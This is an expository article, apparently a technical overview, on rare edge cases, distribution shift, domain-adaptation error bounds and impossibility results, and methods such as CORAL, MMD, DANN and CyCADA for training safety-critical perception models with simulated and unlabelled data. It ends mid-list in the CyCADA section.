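# Unsupervised domain adaptation and simulated training data for safety-critical machine learning

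## Why dangerous cases are rare in training data

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. An engineer collects inputs, such as photographs of streets, labels each with the correct answer, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers now use such models in driver assistance, aircraft, medical imaging and mobile robots, where a wrong answer can injure someone. The situations in which an error does the most harm tend to appear least often in recordings. To work around that shortage, engineers can use unsupervised domain adaptation, which adjusts a model with unlabelled recordings from the place where it will work, or simulation, which generates the missing training examples.

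The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US consensus report covering knowledge up to the end of 2024, defines a safety-critical system as an engineered system whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, the environment or property. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and reactor shutdown systems. In safety engineering, risk depends on both how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, so a very rare event can still account for much of the risk.

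Designers of a safety-critical machine learning system specify its operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend it to operate, such as roads, weather and speeds. Their safety claims apply only under those conditions. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system intended only for freeways, in daytime and good weather.

### Edge cases

An edge case is a rare situation, inside the operational design domain, in which an error may cause harm. For a car that must drive in cities at all hours, a child running out from between parked cars after dark is an edge case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a review of detection methods, similarly defines an edge case as a "novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention". It sets no fixed threshold for rarity, because the threshold depends on the vehicle, its design domain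 and its regulator.

How rare an event seems also depends on how much driving is considered. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a rare situation as one that occurs often enough across a fully deployed fleet to be a problem, yet does not appear in the design documents. An event that happens once per million kilometres may never happen to a given motorist, but a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 kilometres a day, will encounter it about once a day.

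Engineers also speak of corner cases, but they do not agree on how these differ from edge cases. Under one proposal in the 2024 review, an edge case has a single operating parameter at its limit, while a corner case is an unlucky combination of ordinary conditions, such as low sun, a wet road and a white lorry. The 2021 review distinguishes the two mainly by probability of occurrence. The distinction matters little for the supply of training data because both are scarce.

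Edge cases are easy to confuse with outliers, which are inputs far from the bulk of the data, whether or not they endanger anyone. A faulty camera pixel can produce an outlier, and so can a strange object in a field far from the road. The 2024 review does not count such an object as an edge case because it poses no challenge to the vehicle. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) also separates danger from novelty. It defines a "novel scenario" as one that is absent from the training data but carries no extra risk of collision, and a "risky scenario" as one that is present in the training data but can still end in a collision.

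Attackers create adversarial inputs, so how often these inputs occur depends on the attackers' intentions, and logs of ordinary driving are a poor guide to their frequency. In an example from the National Academies, a change too slight for a person to see makes an image-recognition network classify a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Stickers on real objects can have similar effects.

Situations outside the design domain call for a different response from rare situations inside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with traffic signs. A car designed for the European market may reasonably decline to drive where the signs are Chinese, because they are outside its domain, but it has to read a European sign even if that sign appears in only a few training images. In practice the boundary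 is blurred because the car must detect it with the same imperfect sensors. For example, a system that relies on a camera to detect fog will sometimes miss it.

### How much recording a rare event takes

If an event has probability *p* of occurring in each kilometre, independently of the others, a recording of *n* kilometres contains no such event with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For an event that occurs on average once per million kilometres, a million-kilometre recording has a probability of e^(−1), or about 37%, of containing no examples. This probability falls to about 14% for two million kilometres and 5% for three million.

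The same formula gives the number of trials needed to show that a rate is low. If the true rate were 1 in *N*, the probability of seeing no events in *n* trials would be (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is *N* × ln 20, or about 3*N*. A tester who sees no events in 3*N* trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in *N*.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, or about one per 92 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover three times that distance, or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Google's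 test fleet, which had 55 cars at the time of the report, covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

That calculation is lenient because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths (the square of 1.96/0.2), which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a tester needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

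| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

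Ordinary crashes are common enough for road testing to measure, as the last column shows, but severe outcomes are too rare. A larger fleet could drive the required miles in fewer years, but it would not reduce the number of miles. If anything, the mileage estimates are too low. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as a known constant, although they point out that it is an estimate and had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Their formula also counts every mile as equal evidence, even though a million sunny freeway miles reveal little about city streets at night. Strictly speaking, the count starts again if the developer changes the software partway through.

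Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to demonstrate that a car is safe. The same arithmetic applies to collecting training data, but the requirement is stricter because one example is seldom enough to learn from. Recording a hundred examples of an event that occurs once per million kilometres takes, on average, a hundred million kilometres of driving. There are also many kinds of rare event. If there were a thousand kinds, each occurring once per million kilometres, a car would meet one of them about every thousand kilometres, but a million-kilometre recording would still miss about 370 of the kinds.

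### Why averages hide rare cases

Even the rare examples that do reach the training set have little influence on the result. Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over all training examples. If a fraction *r* of the examples are rare cases, that average is

(1 − *r*) × (error on common cases) + *r* × (error on rare cases).

Suppose one case in ten thousand is a rare, dangerous one. A model that errs on 2.00% of common cases and on every rare case has an average error of about 2.01%. A model that handles every rare case correctly but errs on 2.02% of common cases has an average error of about 2.02%. An algorithm that minimizes average error therefore selects the first model.

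The National Academies attribute the problem to this objective, noting that current components "rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events". They propose dividing the design domain into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each based on the potential harm, and weighting errors accordingly during training. Weighting helps with a scenario only if the training data contains examples of it.

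The National Academies compared the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier from 2019 with a common requirement in safety engineering, an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is based on misread images and the second on failures of a system that may have radar and other backups. But no plausible conversion closes a gap of more than seven powers of ten, and the National Academies report concludes that existing learning methods alone will not close it.

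### Distribution shift

The data a model is trained on often differ statistically from the data it receives in use. This difference is called distribution shift. A domain is a setting that produces data, described by a probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) over inputs *x* and their correct labels *y*. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, real or simulated, and the target domain is the setting in which the trained system will work. Hodge and colleagues classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

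In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, while the distribution of correct labels for any given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, a developer might train a vision model on daytime images and deploy it at night. The night images differ in contrast and brightness, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

In label shift, the frequency of each class, *p*(*y*), changes while the appearance of each class, *p*(*x*|*y*), stays the same. A scan reader might flag 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, half of the flagged patients are ill. In a screening programme where one in a hundred has it, only one flagged patient in twelve is ill, although each class of scan looks the same as it did in the clinic.

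Concept shift changes the labelling rule, *p*(*y*|*x*), but not the inputs. For example, if physicians lower the blood-pressure threshold that defines hypertension, some readings that were previously labelled healthy will be labelled hypertensive.

Real changes mix covariate shift and concept shift. Hodge and colleagues give a car meant for US roads but imported to Britain as an example of covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. The correct lane on an empty two-way road also differs, which is concept shift.

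One of the three causes the National Academies name is a gap in coverage, where the training data leave out part of the design domain and the system enters that part. They give the example of a model that has seen stop signs only in ordinary conditions and has trouble with stop signs photographed in harsh ones. In the extreme case, a situation lies within the target distribution's support, the set of situations to which it gives some probability, but outside the source's. Reweighting source examples cannot supply such a situation.

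Developers train on simulations because real recordings of rare and dangerous scenarios are hard to get, but simulations introduce further differences between the training data and the real world.

The last cause follows from the averaging described above, which trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. This trade helps only while the rare cases stay rare. The report's example is a medical-imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital that serves military veterans or a rural population. Patients who were exceptions in the first hospital may be routine in the second, and the error rate then rises even though the model hasn't changed. The report describes this as a frequent problem but gives no measured drop in accuracy.

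### Unlabelled data, synthetic data and the sim-to-real gap

One remedy is unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data so that it works in the target domain. This helps because recordings are often cheaper to obtain than labels. To label an image for object recognition, a person draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. With unsupervised adaptation, a hospital can contribute last year's scans without asking a radiologist to read them again. Mathematical error bounds describe when this can succeed. However, dangerous events are rare in unlabelled target data too, because the recordings contain them only at their natural rate. Adaptation is therefore better suited to a change from day to night than to an event missing from the recordings, such as a child in the road. When no target data exist, labelled or unlabelled, the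 task is domain generalization, and developers train on varied sources in the hope that the model will also work in the new domain.

The other remedy is synthetic data, which is generated by a computer rather than recorded. It may come from a simulator, from a scientific model (equations or rules, based on knowledge of how a system works, that can be run to produce data), or from a generative model, which is fitted to recorded data and produces new examples resembling it. Synthetic data is attractive for safety work because developers can control how often an event appears. A developer can have a child run into the road in every tenth scene instead of driving a million kilometres to record it, provided the generator can produce the child and her behaviour.

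A drawback of synthetic data is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a model trained on simulated data is used on real data. Researchers trace it to two differences. The appearance gap is a difference in how things look to the sensor, such as texture, lighting and camera noise. The content gap is a difference in which objects, events and combinations occur, and how often. *CARLA2Real* (2024), which presents a tool for making images from the driving simulator CARLA look more realistic, defines the appearance gap as a pixel-wise difference and the content gap as differences in the position, frequency, scale and geometry of objects. The pixel-wise definition is a little too narrow, since a simulated street seldom has a real counterpart to compare it with. *Scalable Modular Synthetic Data Generation for Advancing Aerial Autonomy* (2022), on training data for drones, instead compares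 the distributions of appearance in simulated and real data.

Research on the gap between simulated and real data has concentrated on appearance. The survey *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists methods such as better renderers, more realistic sensor models and the translation of simulated images into a realistic style. But a simulator can render a street perfectly and still contain only pedestrians who wait for the light. *Meta-Sim* (2019) argued that content also contributes to the gap, and introduced a method that adjusts the locations, poses and other attributes of simulated objects to match real scenes. The literature review in *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) still found few works on the content gap, and these treated it as label shift, a difference in how often each class of object occurs. Correcting those frequencies solves only part of the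 problem, because many edge cases consist of ordinary objects in a particular arrangement, such as a pedestrian behind a lorry.

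## What unlabelled target data can guarantee

Unlabelled recordings from the target domain show which inputs a system will receive, but not the correct answers. A developer who trains a model on labelled source data therefore cannot measure its error in the target domain. Learning theorists have worked out what the developer can still infer about that error, and under what assumptions.

### The error bound

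Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. It covers yes-or-no classification and any model *h* from a fixed class *H*, such as all linear classifiers over a given set of features:

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½*d* + *λ*

The source error is the share of source inputs that *h* gets wrong, which the developer can estimate from labelled source data.

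The divergence *d* measures how far the two input distributions differ. Any two models in *H* disagree on some set of inputs, which may have different probabilities in the source and target domains. The largest gap between these probabilities, over all pairs of models, is ½*d*. A more familiar distance takes the largest gap over all sets of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues rejected this distance because no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions, and because it includes differences that could not affect any model in *H*.

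The last term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in *H* can reach. Suppose a grey shape is a pedestrian in the simulator's images and a bush in the real ones, and no model in *H* can tell the two apart. Every model then errs on that shape in one domain or the other, so *λ* is at least the shape's share of the images in the domain where it is rarer.

To prove the bound, let *h\** be the model that reaches *λ*. When *h* errs on a target input, either *h\** errs there too or the two models disagree, so the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h\** plus the rate of disagreement in the target domain. By the definition of *d*, that rate exceeds the rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most ½*d*. In the source domain, the models can disagree only where one of them errs, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their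 source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the source and target errors of *h\** sum to *λ*.

The developer can estimate *d* without labels by pooling source and target inputs, tagging each with its origin, and training a classifier to tell the origins apart. If the best such classifier misclassifies a fraction *a* of the source inputs and a fraction *b* of the target inputs, then ½*d* = 1 − (*a* + *b*). Random guessing gives *a* + *b* = 1, so *d* = 0. Perfect separation gives ½*d* = 1, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

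In practice the estimate tends to be too low. The theorem requires the best classifier that pairs of models in *H* can form, and finding it is computationally intractable even for linear models. Ben-David and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier instead, which gives only a lower bound on the divergence. This is a problem for a safety argument because a weak domain classifier makes the target look closer to the source than it is. In their experiments with Amazon product reviews, the estimate still correlated well with the loss from training on one type of product and testing on another. For two of the source domains, books and DVDs, the estimate alone was well above ½, so the bound on error was higher than the error rate of random guessing.

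The full theorem adds a term for the finite number of unlabelled examples. With *m* examples from each domain, this term is 4√((2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*))/*m*), where 1 − *δ* is the confidence level and *v* is the VC dimension of *H*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models in *H* can label in every possible way, and for a linear classifier with 1,600 features it is 1,601. For that classifier at 95% confidence, the term is 0.86 with a million unlabelled examples from each domain, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 12 billion from each. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying the quantities that matter than for certifying an error rate.

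No amount of unlabelled data is enough to estimate *λ*, because *λ* includes the target error of *h\**. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough target labels to estimate it would not need to adapt a source model. They assumed *λ* was negligible for product reviews, reasoning that people praise books and kitchen appliances in much the same words. Later bounds have not solved this problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a source error, a divergence and a term like *λ* in bounds across the field, and notes that quantifying the term like *λ* usually requires some target labels.

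### What the bound allows on a rare hazard

Suppose the source error is 0.02, half the divergence is 0.03 and *λ* is 0.01. The domains are so close that the best domain classifier would be right only 51.5% of the time. Ignoring sampling error, the target error is at most 0.06.

Suppose that one target input in 10,000 shows a particular hazard. A model that misses every instance adds 0.0001 to its target error, and the bound allows an error 600 times as large. In general, if a group of inputs makes up a share *r* of the target data, a bound *B* on the overall error limits the error on the group to *B*/*r*, which is informative only when *B* is smaller than *r*. To guarantee that the model misses at most a tenth of the hazards, the developer would need an overall bound of 0.00001.

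The individual terms would not reveal the problem either. If the hazard never occurs in the source data, its absence adds at most 0.0001 to half the divergence, which is far too little for a domain classifier to detect.

A developer could instead apply the theorem to the hazard alone, with simulated hazards as the source domain and real ones as the target. This removes the averaging problem, but the developer needs real hazard images, which someone has to find among the unlabelled recordings. *λ* for hazards also remains unknown.

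### Weighting the source examples

Importance weighting uses the unlabelled data to change the training itself. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces the strategy to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. It assumes covariate shift. If input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in the source domain and *q*(*x*) in the target domain, the developer multiplies its error during training by *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). The weighted source average then equals the target average:

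Σ *p*(*x*) · [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] · error(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · error(*x*)

If night scenes make up 10% of the source data and 50% of the target data, each night scene gets weight 5 and each day scene 0.56. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs can supply the weights. If it estimates that an input has probability *c* of coming from the target, the input's weight is *c*/(1 − *c*).

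Large weights make the result depend on a few examples. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². In the example above, 1,000 source images are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. If only one of the 1,000 shows a night scene, its weight is 500 and the effective sample size falls to about four. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes error bounds for weighted classifiers that depend on the Rényi divergence, which grows as the weights become more uneven.

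The method fails where the source has no support. If *p*(*x*) is zero and *q*(*x*) is not, the ratio is undefined and there is no source example to weight. The left-hand sum above omits such inputs, so the weighted error can be zero even if the model gets all of them wrong. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this lack of coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning, such as those with image inputs. The 2026 work on unbounded ratios allows the weights to grow without limit, but a ratio must still exist for every input.

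A system can try to avoid the gap by declining to answer some inputs. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) analyses a developer who wants to certify that the error rate on answered inputs is at most *α* while the system answers at least a share *β* of all inputs. Certification is impossible if the share of target inputs without source support exceeds 1 − (1 − *α*)*β*, even if the model is perfect wherever the source has data and however large the samples are. For a 1% error rate and 95% coverage, the limit is 5.95%. If the system must always answer, the limit is *α* itself. A hazard that makes up 0.01% of the target data is far below either limit, so a developer can obtain a valid certificate for a system that fails on every instance of that hazard.

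Importance weighting also counteracts deliberate oversampling of rare events in simulation. If a child runs into the road in one of every 10 simulated scenes but only one of every 10,000 real scenes, those simulated scenes each get a weight of about 0.001. This weight is correct for minimizing the average target error, but it largely cancels the extra emphasis that the oversampling was meant to give these scenes.

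### Impossibility results

The bound needs both a small divergence and a small *λ*. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If the developer drops one of them, then for any algorithm and any sample sizes there is a task that satisfies the remaining assumptions but on which the algorithm has, with probability at least ½, a target error of at least ½.

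Their simplest example places inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source inputs and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points are the target inputs and all have label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two labels. Each model is a threshold that predicts 1 to the left of a cut and 0 to the right. Any two thresholds disagree only on the interval between their cuts, and every interval contains nearly the same share of the source points as of the target points, so the divergence is close to zero. Yet a threshold that fits the source is wrong on nearly every target point. Only *λ*, which is close to 1, reflects the problem, and a developer without target labels cannot distinguish this task from a harmless one in which the even points also have label 0.

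In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) gave a bound that replaces *λ* with the difference between the two domains' labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. They concluded that matching the input distributions and achieving a small source error would then be enough for a small target error. On the interleaved points, all three terms of this bound are at or near zero, but the target error is 1. The bound also needs the condition that the class of models contains the true labelling rule.

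Another pair of examples shows that importance weighting can help or harm even when the developer sees the same data. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and target inputs between 0.9 and 1. The source labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. Without weighting, the best threshold is at 0.7 and gives 0 for every target input. With weighting, only the source inputs above 0.9 count, so the chosen threshold gives 1 for every target input. If the true target labels are all 1, weighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero, but if they are all 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The second case as described violates the covariate shift assumption, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues restore it by interleaving source and target points between 0.9 and 1.

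*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) strengthened the assumptions considerably and still found that the number of samples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) states the result exactly. It assumes that the labelling rule is the same in both domains, that every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target, and that the developer knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect model for the target. With *N* possible inputs, some such class still requires at least √((1 − 2(*ε* + *δ*))*N*) source and target examples in total to reach an error of *ε* with probability 1 − *δ*. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, with *ε* and *δ* both at 0.05, the minimum is about 3 × 10³⁸ examples.

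These are worst cases, and real images are easier because similar images usually have the same label. Under an assumption like this, Ben-David bounds the error from labelling each target input like its nearest source example. One term of the bound shrinks only as *m*^(−1/(*k*+1)), where *m* is the number of source examples and *k* is the number of features. With 100 features, halving that term takes 2¹⁰¹ times as many source examples.

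Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labelled source examples needed falls to what ordinary learning requires. Unlabelled target data also help when the model must be simple, for instance so that people can interpret it. A simple model may have to get one region of inputs wrong to get another right, and the target sample shows which region is more common. Choosing on that basis would sacrifice accuracy on a rare hazard.

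One guarantee in Ben-David's analysis does cover rare cases, and it needs no target data. If every input is at least *C* times as probable in the source as in the target, and the labelling rule is the same in both, the target error is at most the source error divided by *C*. Suppose hazards make up 10% of simulated scenes and the model's error over all simulated scenes is 0.1%. Even if every error falls on a hazard, the model fails on at most 1% of simulated hazards. If each kind of hazard makes up at least half as large a share of simulated hazards as of real ones, *C* is 1/2 and the model fails on at most 2% of real hazards.

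The condition on *C* is hard to meet. *C* is zero if the simulator omits even one kind of real hazard. Simulated images also never match real ones pixel for pixel, so the developer has to compare the domains through a coarser description, such as the positions and speeds of road users, and show that the model's outputs depend only on that description.

### Aligned features and unequal class frequencies

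Many adaptation algorithms try to shrink the divergence by training a network whose internal features have the same distribution in both domains. A classifier then works from those features. Zhao and colleagues showed that matching the distributions in this way can increase the classifier's error on the target domain.

In their example, source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −½, while target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 1½. A model that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere makes no errors in either domain, so *λ* is 0. Shifting the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 aligns them perfectly on the interval from 0 to 1, but the upper half then has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse. At each point, every model is now wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error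 rates sum to 1. The alignment reduced the divergence to zero but raised *λ* from 0 to 1, and the developer cannot observe that rise without target labels.

A better choice of features would avoid that outcome, but even perfectly aligned features cannot avoid error when class frequencies differ between domains, for example when a hazard appears in 50% of simulated images and 1% of real ones.

1. With perfectly aligned features, the model flags the same share *a* of images as hazards in both domains.
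2. Its error is at least |0.50 − *a*| on simulated images and at least |*a* − 0.01| on real ones, because a model that flags too few or too many images is wrong on at least the difference.
3. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49.

Zhao and colleagues prove a version that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of difference between distributions, and gives a weaker figure of about 0.14 here. They acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. *Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation* (2020) derives a similar lower bound for detectors of abnormal inputs that rely on aligned features.

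If training drives the simulated error to zero, the model flags half of all real images. Among 10,000 real images with 100 hazards, it raises at least 4,900 false alarms. A model that is perfect on real images flags only 1% of simulated images, so it misses at least 98% of the simulated hazards. The conflict grows as the share of hazards in the simulated set rises, so a developer who fills that set with rare cases and then aligns its features with those of ordinary recordings has two incompatible aims.

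*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes aligning the features within each class instead, so that simulated hazards resemble real ones and simulated ordinary scenes resemble real ones. The overall feature distributions can then differ as much as the class frequencies do. Alternatively, the developer can weight the simulated classes to match their real frequencies during alignment only. Both methods require information about the target classes that unlabelled data provide only indirectly. If a hazard appears in 0.01% of images, a provisional detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about a hundred ordinary images for every real hazard.

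Zhao and colleagues tested the effect with a standard alignment method on three collections of digit images with different class frequencies. In four adaptation tasks, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The decline fits the theory, although overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve. Alignment can also work very well on average. Apple reports that a method its researchers presented in 2019 used unlabelled images of handwritten digits to raise accuracy on those digits from 67.1% to 98.9% for a model trained on photographed house numbers. That method takes the classifier's decision boundaries into account while aligning, and ten common classes are much easier to handle than one very rare class.

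### Unlabelled samples without edge cases

An unlabelled sample can easily contain no examples of a rare hazard. Aligning a simulation enriched with hazards to such a sample is the extreme case of the conflict above. If hazards make up a share *s* of the simulated images and none of the sample, perfect alignment forces the error rates on the two sets to sum to at least *s*. Training can achieve this alignment only by giving simulated hazards the same features as ordinary scenes, so the model cannot learn the distinction that the simulation was meant to teach.

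The sample can still help if the source contains labelled hazards and the change between domains affects hazards and ordinary scenes alike. Real cameras add noise and shift colours in the same way whether or not a child is running into the road. A model can learn from ordinary pedestrians to cope with these changes and apply that to the child, provided the algorithm leaves the simulated hazards out of the alignment or aligns each class separately. This would not work for an overturned lorry whose underside the simulator renders badly, because ordinary traffic never shows the underside. The developer cannot use the sample to determine which situation applies, and has to rely on knowledge of the sensor and the simulator, or on a few real hazards set aside for testing.

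Guarantees for a hazard that is missing from the source data require stronger assumptions. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) studies the case where one subgroup of the source is never observed. Under its assumptions, a classifier trained on reweighted source data has a bounded target error, but the bound grows with the error in the estimated weighting parameters. The bound is also on average error, so the earlier arithmetic for small groups applies.

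*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) starts from a probability distribution over possible tasks, updates it on the labelled source and unlabelled target samples, and calculates how uncertain the labels of target inputs remain. This uncertainty, *U*, gives a lower bound on the error of any algorithm. For two classes, the bound is *U*²/4 plus the square of the lowest achievable error. By this measure, an unlabelled sample without edge cases helps with edge cases only if it makes their labels less uncertain.

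Averaging hides the rare case here as well. Suppose the labels of ordinary inputs are certain, but those of a hazard that makes up 0.0001 of inputs are equally likely to be either of two values. Then *U* is 0.0001 bits and the floor is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, although every algorithm errs on half the hazards. Dong and colleagues also average over tasks, so hard but rare tasks count for little, which they present as an advantage but is a drawback for safety work.

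*Hidden Tails* (2026) studies the average error over the worst cases directly and shows how much labelled data is needed to learn about them. It considers a single population in which only some cases have labels, so it is not a theory of adaptation. If the worst cases make up a fraction *β* of the population and the sample contains on average *k* labelled examples of them, then for some model classes of VC dimension *v*, any algorithm's expected tail error exceeds the best achievable by at least (1/16)√(*v*/*k*). With *v* = 10, getting within 0.01 of the best takes at least 390 labelled tail examples. At *β* = 0.0001, a random sample needs about 3.9 million labelled cases to include that many on average.

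## How adaptation methods work

Most adaptation algorithms take one of four approaches: they match summary statistics of the two domains' features, train the features against a domain classifier, translate source images into the style of the target, or train the model on its own predictions for target images.

Researchers often compare these algorithms on the GTA5 to Cityscapes benchmark. The source, GTA5, has 24,966 street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with a class label for every pixel. The target, Cityscapes, has real street photographs. The model must assign each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or train. Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report in *DAFormer* that labeling one Cityscapes image by hand takes 1.5 hours, and labeling a street scene in bad weather takes 3.3 hours. They train their algorithm on 2,975 Cityscapes images without labels and score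 it against the labels of 500 others.

The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the tester divides the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class by the number that have the class in the prediction, the true labels or both. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the 19 classes, usually given as a percentage. Trains therefore count as much as the road, although they cover far fewer pixels. *CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which an unadapted network labelled 62.5% of Cityscapes pixels correctly but had an mIoU of only 21.7, in part because it missed trains, riders and bicycles almost entirely.

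### Matching feature statistics

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and classifies the image from those. The simplest adaptation methods add a penalty to the training loss when the features of source and target images have different statistics:

loss = classification loss on source images + *λ* × difference between source and target features

The weight *λ* sets how much the match counts.

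CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the feature covariances of the source and target domains, which measure how pairs of features vary together. With *d* features and covariance matrices *C*ₛ and *C*ₜ for the two domains, the usual penalty is ‖*C*ₛ − *C*ₜ‖²/(4*d*²), where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Some versions also penalize a difference in means.

Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 in the source, with equal probability, and follows a standard bell curve in the target. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so CORAL's penalty is zero. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects the difference because it compares individual examples through a similarity function *k*:

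MMD² = average *k*(*s*, *s*′) + average *k*(*t*, *t*′) − 2 × average *k*(*s*, *t*)

Here *s* and *s*′ are source examples and *t* and *t*′ are target examples. If both domains have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. With *k*(*a*, *b*) = e^(−(*a*−*b*)²/2), the averages in the example are 0.568, 0.577 and 0.551, so MMD² is about 0.04.

The 21 methods that Hoyer and colleagues compare on GTA5 to Cityscapes do not include CORAL or MMD. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) tests both for image classification on Office-Home, a set of object images in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and photographs). Average accuracy over 12 pairs of styles was 62.6% without adaptation, 63.2% with CORAL and 65.0% with MMD.

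### Adversarial alignment

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) replaces the fixed statistic with a domain classifier, a small network that guesses each image's domain from its features. Training changes the two parts of the system in opposite directions:

- the domain classifier minimizes its own loss, *L*(domain);
- the feature network minimizes *L*(task) − *λL*(domain), so it keeps features that help with the task and removes those that reveal the domain.

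Gradient reversal does both in one training step. Training moves each parameter against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter increases. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −*λ* on the backward pass. Suppose a parameter of the feature network has a gradient of 0.3 from the task loss and 0.8 from the domain loss, and *λ* is 0.5. Its combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1, so the step increases the parameter, although the task loss alone would have decreased it.

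DANN reduces the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' error bound, but not the term that can't be computed without target labels. As a result, it may match the features of a real car to those of a simulated bicycle, as Hoffman and colleagues note.

In adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes, adversarial feature alignment raised one network's mIoU from 21.7 to 31.7. Later methods aligned the network's outputs or image patches instead. In the comparison by Hoyer and colleagues, AdaptSeg, which aligns outputs, has an mIoU of 41.4 and PatchAlign has 46.5, but their IoU for the train class is only 7.2 and 2.2.

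### Translating the images

Translation methods change the source images themselves. CyCADA (Hoffman et al.) trains a generator to turn game images into realistic ones, then trains a segmentation network on the translated images with the original labels.

1. An adversarial loss compares the translated images with real ones. A discriminator learns to tell them apart, and the generator learns to make that harder.
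2. A cycle-consistency loss uses a second generator that translates in the opposite direction. It penalizes the pixel-by-pixel difference between an original image and the result of translating it to the other domain and back.
3. A semantic loss uses a classifier trained on the source. It penalizes the generator if that classifier labels an image differently after translation.
4. A further adversarial loss aligns the features of translated and real images, as in DANN.

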